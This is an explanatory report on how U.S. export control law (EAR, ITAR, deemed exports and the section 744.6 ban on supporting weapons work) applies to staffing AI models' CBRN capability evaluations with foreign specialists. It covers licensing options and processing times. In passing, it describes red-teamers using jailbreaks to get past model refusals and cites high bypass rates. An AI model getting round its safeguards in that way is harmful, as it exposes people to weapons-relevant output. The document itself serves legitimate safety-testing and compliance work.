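# Limiting AI capability tests to U.S. persons under export control law

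## Export rules and the testing of dangerous AI capabilities

Companies that build large AI models test them, usually before release, to find out whether the models could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon or carry out a cyberattack. These tests, called capability evaluations, require specialists to write them and judge the answers. Many of those specialists are not American, and U.S. export control law limits the technical information a company may share with them, even when everyone works in the United States.

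Suppose a U.S. citizen in Washington, D.C., tests AI models for signs that they could help with biological weapons, and sends her results to a colleague in Palo Alto, California, who is a British citizen on a work visa. If the results contain controlled technical information, her message legally counts as an export to the United Kingdom, even though nothing crosses a border. The example, apart from the visa, comes from *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* by Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), a law professor and two former State Department lawyers. They argue that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons now hinder tests with the same purpose.

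Many exports are legal without a license. Whether this one needs a license depends on what the results contain and which country counts as the destination.

### What a CBRN evaluation consists of

Bloomfield and colleagues describe a biological evaluation, drawing partly on Anthropic's account of its own testing, and add that developers usually test for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks at the same time. The simplest component is a set of short-answer questions about biological weapons. Someone has to write the questions and decide what counts as a correct answer, so sensitive material can exist before the model produces any output.

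In agent tasks, the model has to work through a chain of steps much as an attacker would, including design work and laboratory protocols. Testers may also set a substitute task with harmless organisms to gauge how inventive the model would be with dangerous ones. In other tests, an evaluator discusses weapon ideas and designs with the model over many turns to see whether it would make an attacker more capable.

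Red-teamers play the part of adversaries and try to defeat the model's safeguards by rewording requests or using "jailbreaks", prompts built to get around a refusal. The team then writes up the dangerous information the model gave and how much effort it took to get it. If the findings are bad, the developer reworks the safeguards, and the engineers who do that may need to see the findings too.

The team usually combines biosecurity experts with red-teamers. Developers also hire outside evaluators, such as Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights, and work with government bodies such as the U.K. AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). So several people, and often several organizations, handle the material. Bloomfield and colleagues give three examples of where an export might occur: a Canadian at an AI company writes prompts to draw out controlled information, an American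 contractor shares a test protocol with a British employee of the developer, and a European academic at a U.S. university reads the final report. One evaluation could therefore involve several exports to several countries under two agencies' rules.

### The two sets of regulations

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and the technical data about them. In biology, the EAR apply to proprietary information on producing certain pathogens and toxins, while the ITAR apply to agents designed or modified for military use. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*, a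 compliance guide for the laboratory's staff, also lists the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as regulators of nuclear work.

Both the EAR and the ITAR apply to information as well as objects. The EAR covers "technology", which the Bureau of Industry and Security currently defines as information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item. This information can take any form, including speech, formulae and computer files. The ITAR covers "technical data", a similar category for military items. Both exclude information that is already public, but a company's confidential test results would generally not meet the conditions for this exclusion.

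Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, an essay from the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, argues that whether information is controlled does not depend on whether a person or a model composed it. The institute also tested public models from four leading U.S. developers, with help from an expert who used to make ITAR classification assessments for DDTC. The testers asked plain questions, without jailbreaks, and every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of military item. The trial was only a proof of concept. Nobody built anything to check that the answers were accurate, and the institute withheld the categories to avoid showing others where to look, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. Still, the results make it hard to assume that an evaluation of a current model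 will turn up nothing controlled.

According to the same essay, the models that companies use internally may lack the safeguards of the public version, so a foreign employee who questions one could receive controlled information directly from it. The British tester in the Palo Alto case could therefore get such information by prompting the model himself, without an email from Washington.

### Export, deemed export and foreign person

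Under section 734.13 of the EAR, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export*, a shipment or transmission out of the United States is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is also an export, known as a "deemed export". The ITAR do not use the phrase in quite the same way, but the effect is similar because disclosing technical data to a foreign person is an export wherever it happens. According to Berkeley Lab, training a foreign national to design or develop a military item is also an export.

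A release can be an ordinary event. The examples in Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, written for researchers, include conversations, documents, demonstrations and access to information on a screen.

For these purposes, a U.S. person is a U.S. citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green card holder), or a protected refugee or asylee. Any other individual is a foreign person. In the opening case, the British colleague in Palo Alto is a foreign person because he holds only a visa. If he held a green card, he would be a U.S. person, and sending him the results would not be a deemed export. A "citizens only" staffing rule is therefore stricter than the deemed export rule requires, although Bloomfield and colleagues write at one point of limiting tests to U.S. citizens.

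The two regimes also differ on which country receives the export. Under the EAR, a release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains, it counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. If the British tester was once an Indian citizen, his employer has exported to the United Kingdom under the EAR, and to both the United Kingdom and India under the ITAR. Whoever staffs the test therefore needs to know his past citizenships as well as his current status.

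### Two different restrictions that mention U.S. persons

No provision of the EAR requires a company to staff a capability evaluation with U.S. persons. The deemed export rule covers releases of controlled technology to foreign persons, so a company that admits only U.S. persons to the project has no deemed export to license. The company chooses this way of complying. It could instead obtain a license, rely on a rule that makes one unnecessary, or withhold the controlled portion from particular colleagues while they work on the rest. Stony Brook University tells its researchers that foreign status alone does not create a deemed export or bar anyone from a project. The ITAR are less flexible. For controlled biological data, Bloomfield and colleagues see only the options of restricting access to U.S. persons or getting authorization from DDTC.

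The EAR separately restrict what U.S. persons may do, regardless of what other people get to see. Congress called for controls of this type in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) amended the EAR to implement them. The current text is section 744.6, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. U.S. persons need a license to "support" the design, development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world, or of nuclear explosive devices in most countries. Support includes performing any service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" that work. BIS can infer knowledge from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

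For the purposes of section 744.6, "U.S. person" has a wider meaning than it has in a staffing policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security definition includes citizens, permanent residents, protected individuals, companies organized under U.S. law and "any person in the United States". Under this definition, a British tester in Palo Alto is a U.S. person under rules about what he does, but still a foreign person under rules about what he receives. Replacing him with an American removes the deemed export but doesn't avoid section 744.6, which applies equally to both of them.

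An evaluation might count as support for a weapons program, since a tester who gets a model to describe steps toward a biological weapon has, in a loose sense, helped to produce a design. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not count, because testing a model to prevent misuse is fundamentally different from developing a weapon, but they worry that researchers will hold back for fear of prison until BIS confirms this. The wording of the prohibition partly supports them, since it concerns work on actual weapons and a safety test does not produce one. But the phrase "may assist or benefit" is broad, section 744.6 has no exclusion for safety testing, and the EAR's license exceptions do not apply to the weapons prohibitions. The risk looks small for a genuine evaluation, but only BIS can settle the question.

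Both restrictions are separate from the order BIS gave Anthropic on June 12, 2026. According to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), BIS told the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two named models.

### Penalties

The Export Control Reform Act sets the penalties for breaking the EAR in section 4819 of title 50 (GovInfo, *Penalties*). A willful violation carries a fine of up to $1,000,000 and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The statute's maximum civil penalty is $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Commerce can also revoke a violator's licenses and bar it from exporting, which could hurt a company with customers or staff abroad more than the fine.

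Inflation adjustments have since raised the fixed civil amount to $374,474, which was set in 2025 and still appears in the August 2026 text of the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. The amount did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from publishing the October 2025 price data needed for the calculation, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

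A separate statute, the Arms Export Control Act, sets the penalties for ITAR violations. A person convicted under that act can also lose the right to export under the EAR for up to ten years.

Criminal liability requires the government to prove willfulness. Civil liability is strict, according to Just Security, so an honest mistake about whether a transcript was controlled would not by itself excuse the company. The maximum civil penalty applies to each violation, and sharing an evaluation's controlled results with five foreign colleagues might count as five violations or more.

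It is unclear how likely BIS is to pursue such a case. David Peters, the bureau's head of export enforcement, considers current fines too low, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. But the largest settlement he cited there, $252 million from Applied Materials, was for chipmaking equipment that went to a company on a U.S. trade blacklist, which is very different from a safety team sharing test results in California.

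### The argument that the rules weaken safety testing

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that export licensing can be too slow for AI evaluations. Many of the best biosecurity specialists are citizens of Canada, the United Kingdom or EU countries. Evaluations generate information that may be controlled, so a developer may need a license to share it with them. A first license from either agency can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish an evaluation in weeks. A developer can delay its model's release, keep foreign specialists off the test, or go ahead and risk a violation. It could also test less, which Bloomfield and colleagues consider worse than excluding foreign specialists. They want the agencies to issue guidance and create narrow exemptions.

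This claim needs testing, and some parts are weaker than others. The legal premise is sound, since sharing information can count as an export even if the information never leaves the building. The claim about timing is less certain. Both agencies can issue authorizations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, so a developer that knows who will be on its team could wait for approval once rather than for every model. This helps only partly, because an application has to specify the information to be shared, and developers run evaluations because they don't yet know what the model will produce.

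Whether a license is needed also depends on the tester's country. Under the EAR, certain biological technologies need no license for members of the Australia Group, a 43-member export control group of mostly Western allies, and the specialists in question come largely from such countries. The British tester in Palo Alto may therefore avoid much of the delay, unless the material falls under the ITAR.

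There is little evidence about what companies do in practice. Bloomfield and colleagues do not name an evaluation that a developer postponed, cut down or closed to foreign staff because of export rules. Their best evidence is OpenAI's October 27, 2025 submission to the White House, which listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general authorizations to run CBRN tests without individual licenses. The submission shows that a major developer considers the problem worth raising with the government. But OpenAI was asking for relief from regulation, which gave it a reason to describe the burden as heavy.

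Export rules can also encourage testing, as the paper acknowledges. If a public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, the developer may be responsible for that export too. A company that takes this risk seriously has a reason to test more thoroughly before release, provided it can do so without breaking the same rules during the test.

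## Working out whether a test needs an export license

Before sharing test material with a foreign colleague, a developer has to work out what the material is, whether an exclusion for public information covers it, which country counts as the recipient, and what the work is for. Answering these questions in order saves effort, because most information outside the control lists can go to most people without a license. But the developer has to check the purpose of the work in every case, because the EAR's ban on supporting weapons programs also applies to people who use only public information.

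### Which control list covers the material

The first step is to check the ITAR, because an item on the State Department's U.S. Munitions List is outside Commerce's jurisdiction. Category XIV of that list covers weaponized biological agents. *Controlled Items*, a guide from Oregon Health & Science University, describes these as agents developed or modified to cause more casualties in people or livestock, degrade equipment or damage crops. This wording may be old, since the guide cites two pathogen entries, 1C352 and 1C360, that do not appear in Commerce's 2023 revision of its pathogen controls. A company should therefore take the exact criteria from the current list, in 22 CFR 121.1.

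Instructions for altering an ordinary pathogen in the ways that Category XIV describes would probably count as technical data, even if nobody made the altered version. A model's answers to questions about the pathogen do not make the pathogen itself a military item. Category XIV also covers some of the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly.

If the ITAR do not apply, the company checks the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of item a code. Entry 1C351 names dozens of human and animal viruses, bacteria and toxins. Entry 1C353 covers genetic elements and genetically modified organisms connected with listed agents, and 1C354 covers plant pathogens. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) revised 1C351 and 1C353 in December 2024, and MIT's *Export Control Human and Animal Materials Pathogens Quick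 Guide* (2026) still sorts laboratory material under those two codes.

These entries control physical things. Entry 1C351, for example, applies to isolated live cultures and extracted toxins. An evaluation produces text, so the relevant entry is usually 1E001, which covers technology for the "development" or "production" of listed materials. Entry 1E351 covers technology for disposing of them. A genetic sequence in a model's answer is therefore not a controlled genetic element, though it might be technology for producing one.

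Entry 1E001 incorporates the EAR's General Technology Note, which limits the control to information "required" to develop or produce the listed item. An unpublished method for producing a particular listed agent could meet that standard, but a general account of how laboratories grow bacteria normally would not.

The rules leave some doubt about whether early-stage work needs a license. Entry 1E001 covers both development and production, but section 742.2, which sets the license requirement for biological items, mentions only technology for production and disposal. A cautious company would treat design information as controlled unless BIS told it otherwise. Neither 1E001 nor 1E351 mentions technology for using a pathogen once someone has it. Bloomfield and colleagues include methods for weaponizing agents among the information the EAR could cover, but those methods seem to fit the ITAR's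 Category XIV better.

Laboratory and production equipment has its own entries on the control list, with matching controls on technology. When BIS added automated peptide synthesizers in December 2024, it predicted that universities and biochemical companies would apply for deemed export licenses to give foreign students and staff access to the technology. It estimated about 40 license applications a year under the new control. BIS evidently expects deemed exports in ordinary biological research, so an AI company could not easily argue that the concept was meant for other industries.

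Information is classified as EAR99 if the EAR cover it but no entry on the Commerce Control List describes it. It can go to most people without a license, subject to embargoes and the restrictions on weapons work.

Tests of a model's nuclear capabilities need a separate check. Department of Energy regulations in 10 CFR part 810 govern assistance to foreign atomic energy activities. The Atomic Energy Act also defines a category of information called Restricted Data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of material for them, unless the government has declassified the information. The government has long maintained that information can be Restricted Data even if a private person worked it out independently, and a model's output could raise the same issue. Limiting the test to U.S. persons would not solve this problem, because access to Restricted Data requires a security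 clearance.

### Prompts, outputs, grading keys and reports

A short prompt rarely contains controlled information, since a question about how to produce a toxin does not include the method. A prompt for an agent task is riskier if it includes part of a protocol for the model to correct or finish. It also matters who wrote the prompt and who reads it. If a Canadian evaluator in San Francisco writes a prompt from her own knowledge, the company has released nothing to her. She can show it to an American colleague in the same office without a deemed export, but showing it to a South African colleague could be one.

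Outputs are harder to manage because nobody knows what they contain until the model has produced them, so a foreign tester would read an output before anyone could classify it. According to Just Security, an expert typically needs hours to compare technical details with the regulations, so classifying a few hundred transcripts could take longer than running the test.

Whether an answer is controlled may also depend on whether it is correct. A protocol that doesn't work is arguably not information "required" to produce anything, so a model's wrong answer might fall outside 1E001. But recognizing the mistake takes an expert, and an answer with one wrong step may still contain several controlled steps.

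Models from four U.S. developers all produced probable ITAR technical data in the Law Reform Institute's trial, but the trial gives only a rough idea of how often models would produce such data. The institute did not report how many answers qualified, and outsiders cannot tell whether the categories it withheld included biological agents. It also looked only for ITAR technical data, so it did not measure how much EAR technology the same models would produce. A real evaluation might produce more controlled data, since red-teamers use jailbreaks and the institute did not. Just Security cites research in which professional red-teamers got past models' safety defenses more than 70 percent of the time.

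A grading key is probably the most sensitive document in the test, because an expert has collected the correct steps in one place, while a model's answers may be wrong. If the expert draws on unpublished laboratory experience, the key could contain production technology even before a model answers any questions. The key is easier to handle than a model's output because the company can classify it before the test begins.

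A test report can contain both harmless and controlled information. A model's score of 70 percent reveals no production method, but an appendix of transcripts might. A reviewer's explanation of why an answer would fail could be more sensitive than the answer itself, because it may contain the correction. The controls apply to the information rather than the whole document, so a company can share the scores widely and restrict the appendix.

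### Public information and new combinations of it

Much of what is known about pathogens is in journals and textbooks, and neither the EAR nor the ITAR controls information published there. Section 734.7 of the EAR (the eCFR's *Published*) treats unclassified technology as "published" once it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* lists further exclusions, including material from published patents and from courses in a university's catalog. A grading key that an expert assembled entirely from such sources would have a good claim to be outside the EAR.

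The ITAR's exclusion for information in the "public domain" is narrower than the EAR's version. Just Security explains that the ITAR's exclusion covers information released through specific channels, such as bookstores and public libraries, whereas the EAR's includes any website open to the public. Information that appears only on a website might therefore be exempt from the EAR but still count as technical data under the ITAR. A company that relies on public sources should record where each one appeared, in case the ITAR apply.

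Both regimes also exclude "fundamental research". Section 734.8 of the EAR defines it as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A company's confidential evaluation usually wouldn't qualify. An academic who signs a nondisclosure agreement to join the evaluation has probably accepted such a restriction. Even without an agreement, the exclusion would cover only the results of the research, not a controlled grading key that the company gave the academic.

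Just Security argues that the public-information exclusions often do not apply to model outputs, because a model can combine scattered facts into structured guidance, or extrapolate beyond them, and so produce information that no single source contains. Some training data may also not meet the legal definitions of public information. And a model's answer goes to one user, so it is not a publication even if anyone can use the model.

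The point about one user is the weakest of these, because an answer does not have to be a publication if the information in it is already public. A model that repeats a paragraph from a textbook has not released controlled technology, even in a private conversation. Just Security concedes that many outputs merely reproduce public information and would qualify for the exclusions.

The argument from new combinations is more persuasive, but it is unclear how much a model has to add. If every step in an answer comes from a published paper and the model has only put the steps in order, a company could say that it shared only public facts. BIS could reply that nobody had published the correct order. Just Security cites no decision in which either agency treated such a compilation as newly controlled, so neither side can point to a settled answer. An answer is safest if a reviewer can trace all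 of it to a single public source. It is less safe if it lists facts from separate papers, and least safe if it includes a step that the reviewer cannot find anywhere.

Another argument for treating outputs as free to share is constitutional. Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the First Amendment may give model algorithms or outputs "some degree of protection". They discuss the licensing of models and the classification of research, so a court would have to decide how far the argument applies to a company that shows transcripts to its own staff. A compliance officer could raise the argument in defense once an investigation had begun, but it would be a weak reason to skip a license.

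### Which country receives the information

If the material is controlled and no exclusion applies, the next step is to check the recipient's nationality. Until December 2023, the EAR required a license to export information on producing most listed pathogens and toxins to any country, including Canada and the United Kingdom. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) ended the requirement for members of the Australia Group, with two exceptions.

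BIS explained that each member already had effective export controls. In 2021, BIS had approved about 1,000 applications to send the items and technology in question to member countries and refused none. It expected the change to reduce applications by roughly 1,000 a year.

The two exceptions are the toxins ricin and saxitoxin. Technology for producing them still needs a license for every foreign destination, including Canada. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a Canadian who writes prompts to obtain a ricin protocol. Releasing the resulting protocol to her could require a license, although releasing information on most other listed toxins would not. A developer that wants to use Australia Group nationals without licenses should therefore check whether its question set covers either toxin.

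Allies get much less relief under the ITAR. The regulations have some exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, but Bloomfield and colleagues note that these exemptions do not cover controlled information about biological agents, so even nationals of these countries need authorization from DDTC. Authorization is very hard to obtain for nationals of some countries, including China, which section 126.1 of the ITAR lists among the countries for which the State Department's policy is to deny applications.

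The ITAR count past citizenships and the EAR do not, so a person who has held more than one can be treated differently under the two regimes. An evaluator who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian under the EAR, so she can see most biological technology without a license. Under the ITAR, showing her technical data is an export to both Canada and China, and the export to China falls under the policy of denial. A Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada would also count as Canadian under the EAR, so an employer has to ask each person the order in which they acquired citizenships and residencies.

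### What the work is for

Under sections 744.2 to 744.4 of the EAR, material that would otherwise need no license, including unlisted items, requires one if the exporter knows that someone will use it for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability and that an exporter has to resolve suspicious circumstances before going ahead. Sharing EAR99 test results with a vetted colleague on a safety team should raise no problem. If an unfamiliar outside evaluator wants only the most dangerous transcripts and can't explain why, the exporter would have to resolve that suspicion before sharing them.

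Section 744.6 bans U.S. persons from supporting weapons work, even when the work uses public information. Under the eCFR text, the EAR's exclusions for published information and fundamental research limit newer restrictions on chipmaking, but not the prohibitions on weapons work. An evaluation built entirely from published papers would pass every earlier step but could still, in theory, fall under this ban.

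The ban on services used to be narrower. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it covered services that a U.S. person knew would "directly assist" chemical or biological weapons work. *Don't forget expansion under US export controls of restrictions on US persons*, a client note from the law firm BCLP, describes a March 2021 expansion that defined "support". Under the old wording, an evaluator could argue that a safety test did not directly assist anyone. That argument is weaker under the current wording, "may assist or benefit", because possible or indirect help can count.

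Good-faith testing should still fall outside the ban, both because a safety test arguably produces no weapon and because the ban requires knowledge. An evaluator who writes up a model's answers for the engineers who build its safeguards knows of no weapons project that would benefit. If she learned that a colleague was passing the transcripts to such a project, her position would change, and the work could no longer reasonably be called a safety test.

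CSET's essay, written during the Biden administration, lists activities that take place entirely within the United States, with no foreign persons involved, among those that the EAR and ITAR do not or could not reach. That would exclude a domestic evaluation involving only U.S. persons. However, the ban covers biological weapons work "in or by any country or destination worldwide", with no exception for the United States, and Bloomfield and colleagues read it as applying domestically, so CSET's general statement is not a safe basis for ignoring the ban.

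CSET also argues that the ban raises no prior restraint problem under the First Amendment (a prior restraint is a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking), because it regulates what people do rather than the information they release. That reasoning is disputable when the activity consists of asking a model questions and writing down the answers. It also does not apply to the deemed export rule, which regulates the release of information.

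A developer that wants certainty can ask BIS. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) directs people who need help with licensing requirements to the procedure in section 748.3. An answer about the EAR would not settle what the ITAR requires. Applying for a license would be more awkward, because the company would be seeking permission to support weapons work while maintaining that it does not support such work. BIS can also notify a U.S. person on its own initiative that an activity needs a license, but a company can't treat the lack of a notice as approval, because section 744.6 still applies to people who have not received one.

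Bloomfield and colleagues reported in December 2025 that BIS had issued no explicit guidance on whether safety testing falls under the ban. As of August 13, 2026, BIS had not amended the section since January 2025. An executive order of June 2, 2026 led to a voluntary review of advanced models before release, which HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes as giving the government a first look at them. That review concerns the government's access to models, not which of a developer's evaluators may read the results. Because BIS can publish answers to common questions or issue advisory opinions without amending the regulations, a company should check for newer guidance before assuming there is still none.

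### A six-person team

Suppose a U.S. developer wants six people to read the appendix to a biological evaluation. Three are at its San Francisco office: a U.S. citizen, a green-card holder, and a Canadian. The others are a Briton in London, a Chinese national in the United States on a work visa, and a South African in Boston who also holds a visa. None of the last four has ever held another citizenship or permanent residency. The appendix contains three confidential passages that no exclusion covers: a production method for a virus listed in 1C351, a production method for ricin, and a design for a modified agent that falls under Category XIV. The company has no license or other authorization yet.

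| Team member | Listed virus (EAR) | Ricin (EAR) | Modified agent (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. citizen | No license | No license | No authorization needed |
| Green-card holder | No license | No license | No authorization needed |
| Canadian in San Francisco | No license | License | Authorization needed |
| Briton in London | No license | License | Authorization needed |
| Chinese national on a work visa | License | License | Authorization needed, with a policy of denial |
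| South African in Boston | License | License | Authorization needed |

Under the EAR, four of the six can read the virus passage without a license. The U.S. citizen and the green-card holder are U.S. persons, so showing it to them inside the country is not an export. The green-card holder's nationality makes no difference, even if he is a Chinese citizen. Showing it to the Canadian and the Briton is an export, but it needs no license because their countries belong to the Australia Group. China and South Africa do not belong, so the company needs a license for the other two. Australia Group membership does not remove the license requirement for the ricin passage, so only the two U.S. persons can read it without one.

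Under the ITAR, the same two U.S. persons can read the design for the modified agent, and the other four need authorization. The ITAR therefore treat the Canadian and the South African alike, although the EAR treat them differently for most pathogens. The company could probably make a reasonable application for the Canadian, the Briton and the South African, but it should expect a refusal for the Chinese national.

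Whether the company needs a license also depends on where people are. If the U.S. citizen opened the virus passage on a trip to Beijing, the company would have exported it and would need a license or an exception. The Briton in London also cannot share the passage freely with everyone in his office. BIS treats a release to a colleague from a third country as a "deemed reexport", which can need its own license. If the colleague were South African, the company would have to get a license before he could read the passage.

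Section 744.6 covers almost the whole team. The U.S. citizen and the green-card holder count as U.S. persons under it wherever they are, and the Canadian, the Chinese national and the South African do while they are in the United States. The Briton in London is not a U.S. person, but CSET notes that the ban can also affect foreigners abroad who act on behalf of one, which could include him because his employer is a U.S. company.

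## Keeping foreign specialists on the team

Four members of the six-person team (the Canadian, the Briton, the Chinese national and the South African) cannot read the whole appendix without government approval. The developer can apply for approval, rely on a license exception, or keep the controlled passages from these four. It would probably need to combine these options, because a BIS license does not cover ITAR material and an exception may cover a foreign government's testers but not the developer's own staff.

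### Applying for a license

The developer would apply to BIS for the virus and ricin passages, and to DDTC for the design of the modified agent. BIS charges no application fee, so the cost is mostly staff time and legal advice. For a deemed export, BIS expects the specialist's résumé and immigration details, a description of the technology, and an explanation of how the developer will keep the specialist away from other controlled material.

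BIS can refer the application to other agencies, which then have 30 days to make a recommendation, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. If the agencies disagree, the application goes to one committee and, if necessary, a second. The review period pauses only in a few situations, such as when the applicant has to answer a request for more information.

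DDTC's process begins earlier, because a company must register before it can apply for anything (Congressional Research Service, *Transfer of Defense Articles*, 2026). It must then renew the registration and pay a fee every year. The lowest fee has been $3,000 since January 2025, which is trivial for a large AI developer but less so for a small evaluation firm. If the company can't tell whether the ITAR or the EAR covers its material, it can ask DDTC for a ruling, which adds another wait.

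DDTC normally uses a license called a DSP-5 for a foreign employee. An outside evaluator, such as a British consultancy, would more likely need a technical assistance agreement, which authorizes a U.S. company to disclose technical data to foreign persons. DDTC consults other State Department bureaus and may refer the application to the Defense Department for a technical and security review. It can approve the application, approve it with conditions, deny it, or return it "without action" because it falls short in ways the company can correct. A company whose application is returned can fix it, but has lost the weeks it spent waiting.

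License applications for evaluations are usually hard to write because the developer has to describe information that does not exist yet. The developer could ask for permission to share "production methods for listed toxins generated by models under test". But the model may produce something outside a category that is too narrow, and the agencies may read one that is too broad as a request to share almost anything and attach conditions that make the license useless. An application to share a grading key avoids this problem because the key already exists.

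Because DDTC would probably refuse an application for the Chinese national, the developer has to plan the ITAR part of the test without her.

An employer that petitions for an H-1B worker must certify on Form I-129 either that it needs no export license to release technology to the worker or that it will get one before giving access. In *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, a client alert from the law firm Buchalter, Upadhyay (2026) warns employers not to treat this as a routine checkbox. A certification that no license is needed may be true when the company hires someone to write ordinary software but out of date when it moves her to a biological evaluation two years later. Managers who lend staff to a test should therefore ask for a new export review.

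### Authorizations that last several years

Multiyear authorizations for named people suit a developer that tests every new model. According to the Congressional Research Service, DDTC licenses last four years, unless the exporter uses up the authorized value or quantity first, and DDTC approves agreements for up to ten years. A ten-year agreement with an outside evaluator could last through many generations of models. The developer must keep its records for five years after the approval expires.

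These authorizations work best for a stable team and a predictable test. A new specialist not named in the authorization has to wait for an amendment or a separate license. Adding a subject can cause the same delay, because an agreement that covers modified bacteria, for example, would not cover new questions about military chemicals. Before each test, the company should check that the authorization covers the people, their nationalities and employers, where they will work, and the material they will read.

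Bloomfield and colleagues want the agencies to explain how developers can use these longer authorizations for AI evaluations, which suggests that few developers have a proven example to follow. But the rules don't require developers to wait for that guidance before applying. Applying early is probably the most useful step for a company that expects to hire the same British and Canadian experts again.

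### License Exception GOV and the UK AI Security Institute

License exceptions allow an export under the EAR without an individual license if it meets set conditions. The exception that sounds most suitable, Strategic Trade Authorization, lets companies share many controlled technologies with nationals of close allies. However, it is of little use for a biological evaluation because the eCFR's *§ 740.20 License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* excludes technology relating to most listed pathogens, controlled genetic elements and some toxins.

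License Exception GOV is more promising for tests with an allied government. The eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* sets out the exception, and paragraph (c) allows exports to an agency of a "cooperating government" for its official use within the territory of any cooperating government. The United Kingdom is a cooperating government, and the UK AI Security Institute should count as an agency because it is part of a British government department.

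GOV could therefore probably cover a transfer of controlled biological technology to the institute's staff in London. The exception excludes several kinds of item, but not biological technology. One exclusion refers to a paragraph about firearms and certain other equipment in the section on Strategic Trade Authorization. That section's ban on pathogen technology is in a different paragraph, so the exclusion does not cover it.

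GOV would have little practical benefit, because most technology for producing pathogens already needs no license for the United Kingdom. It would matter mainly for the two exceptions, ricin and saxitoxin.

Even for these toxins, the exception does not cover the developer's own British employees, because they don't work for the British government. A British company working for the institute could not safely rely on it either, because paragraph (c) doesn't mention contractors, while the part of GOV about the U.S. government expressly includes some of them. If an institute official wanted to read the material during a visit to San Francisco, the developer should ask BIS beforehand, because the condition about territory might not be met.

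Joint testing with the U.S. government would not automatically solve these problems. One part of GOV covers companies that support a U.S. program with a foreign government, but it excludes items controlled because they could contribute to chemical or biological weapons. A U.S. agency carrying out such a program can use GOV to send material itself, but not merely to pass on a company's material for the company's convenience.

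GOV's paragraph on allied governments also excludes nuclear nonproliferation items and a defined group of cybersecurity items, so it would not cover every part of a combined CBRN and cyber test. No EAR exception can authorize the release of ITAR technical data. The developer should have a fallback even for the material GOV does cover, because BIS can suspend or revoke any exception without notice (eCFR, *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions*).

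### Processing times and a three-week test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025, taking an average of 62 days each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The average was 60 days in 2024 and 38 days in 2023. BIS notes that the 2025 average was below the 90-day statutory benchmark despite a 43-day government shutdown.

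A July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) attributes delays to the Commerce Department's loss of roughly 20 percent of its staff. The letter compares 2025 with 2023 and leaves out 2024. Most of the rise in the average processing time had already happened by 2024, so staff losses in 2025 cannot explain all of it. But the official average covers only applications that BIS has finished processing, so it can look stable while applicants with difficult, undecided cases wait much longer.

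Two industry surveys suggest that license applications can take much longer than BIS's 38-day average for 2023. Companies in the CSIS survey reported much longer averages, although many of them export semiconductor products. The US-China Business Council (2026) describes applications that have been pending for one to two years. Its survey covers trade with China, so it is weak evidence about the wait for a South African evaluator, but it suggests that a developer applying for a Chinese evaluator could face a long delay.

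Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported in September that, according to a U.S. official, DDTC took an average of 43 days to process all licenses over three years. Neither agency's figure is specific to releases to foreign employees, and applications involving AI evaluations could take longer because reviewers have little experience with them.

Suppose the developer runs a three-week biological evaluation and wants the South African specialist to read the virus, ricin and modified-agent material, which requires approval from both agencies. The developer has already registered with DDTC and files both applications on the day it wants to begin. The table assumes that each agency takes its average time.

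| Event | Test starts without the licenses | Test waits for both licenses | Multiyear authorizations already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test begins | Day 0 | Day 62 | Day 0 |
| Specialist can read ITAR material | Day 43 | Day 62, when the test begins | Day 0 |
| Specialist can read EAR material | Day 62 | Day 62 | Day 0 |
| Test ends | Day 21 | Day 83 | Day 21 |

If the test starts without the licenses, it ends 22 days before DDTC decides and 41 days before BIS decides. The specialist can review the results afterwards and might catch a grading error, but she cannot change the questions while the test is running. If the company waits for the licenses, the process takes almost 12 weeks instead of three.

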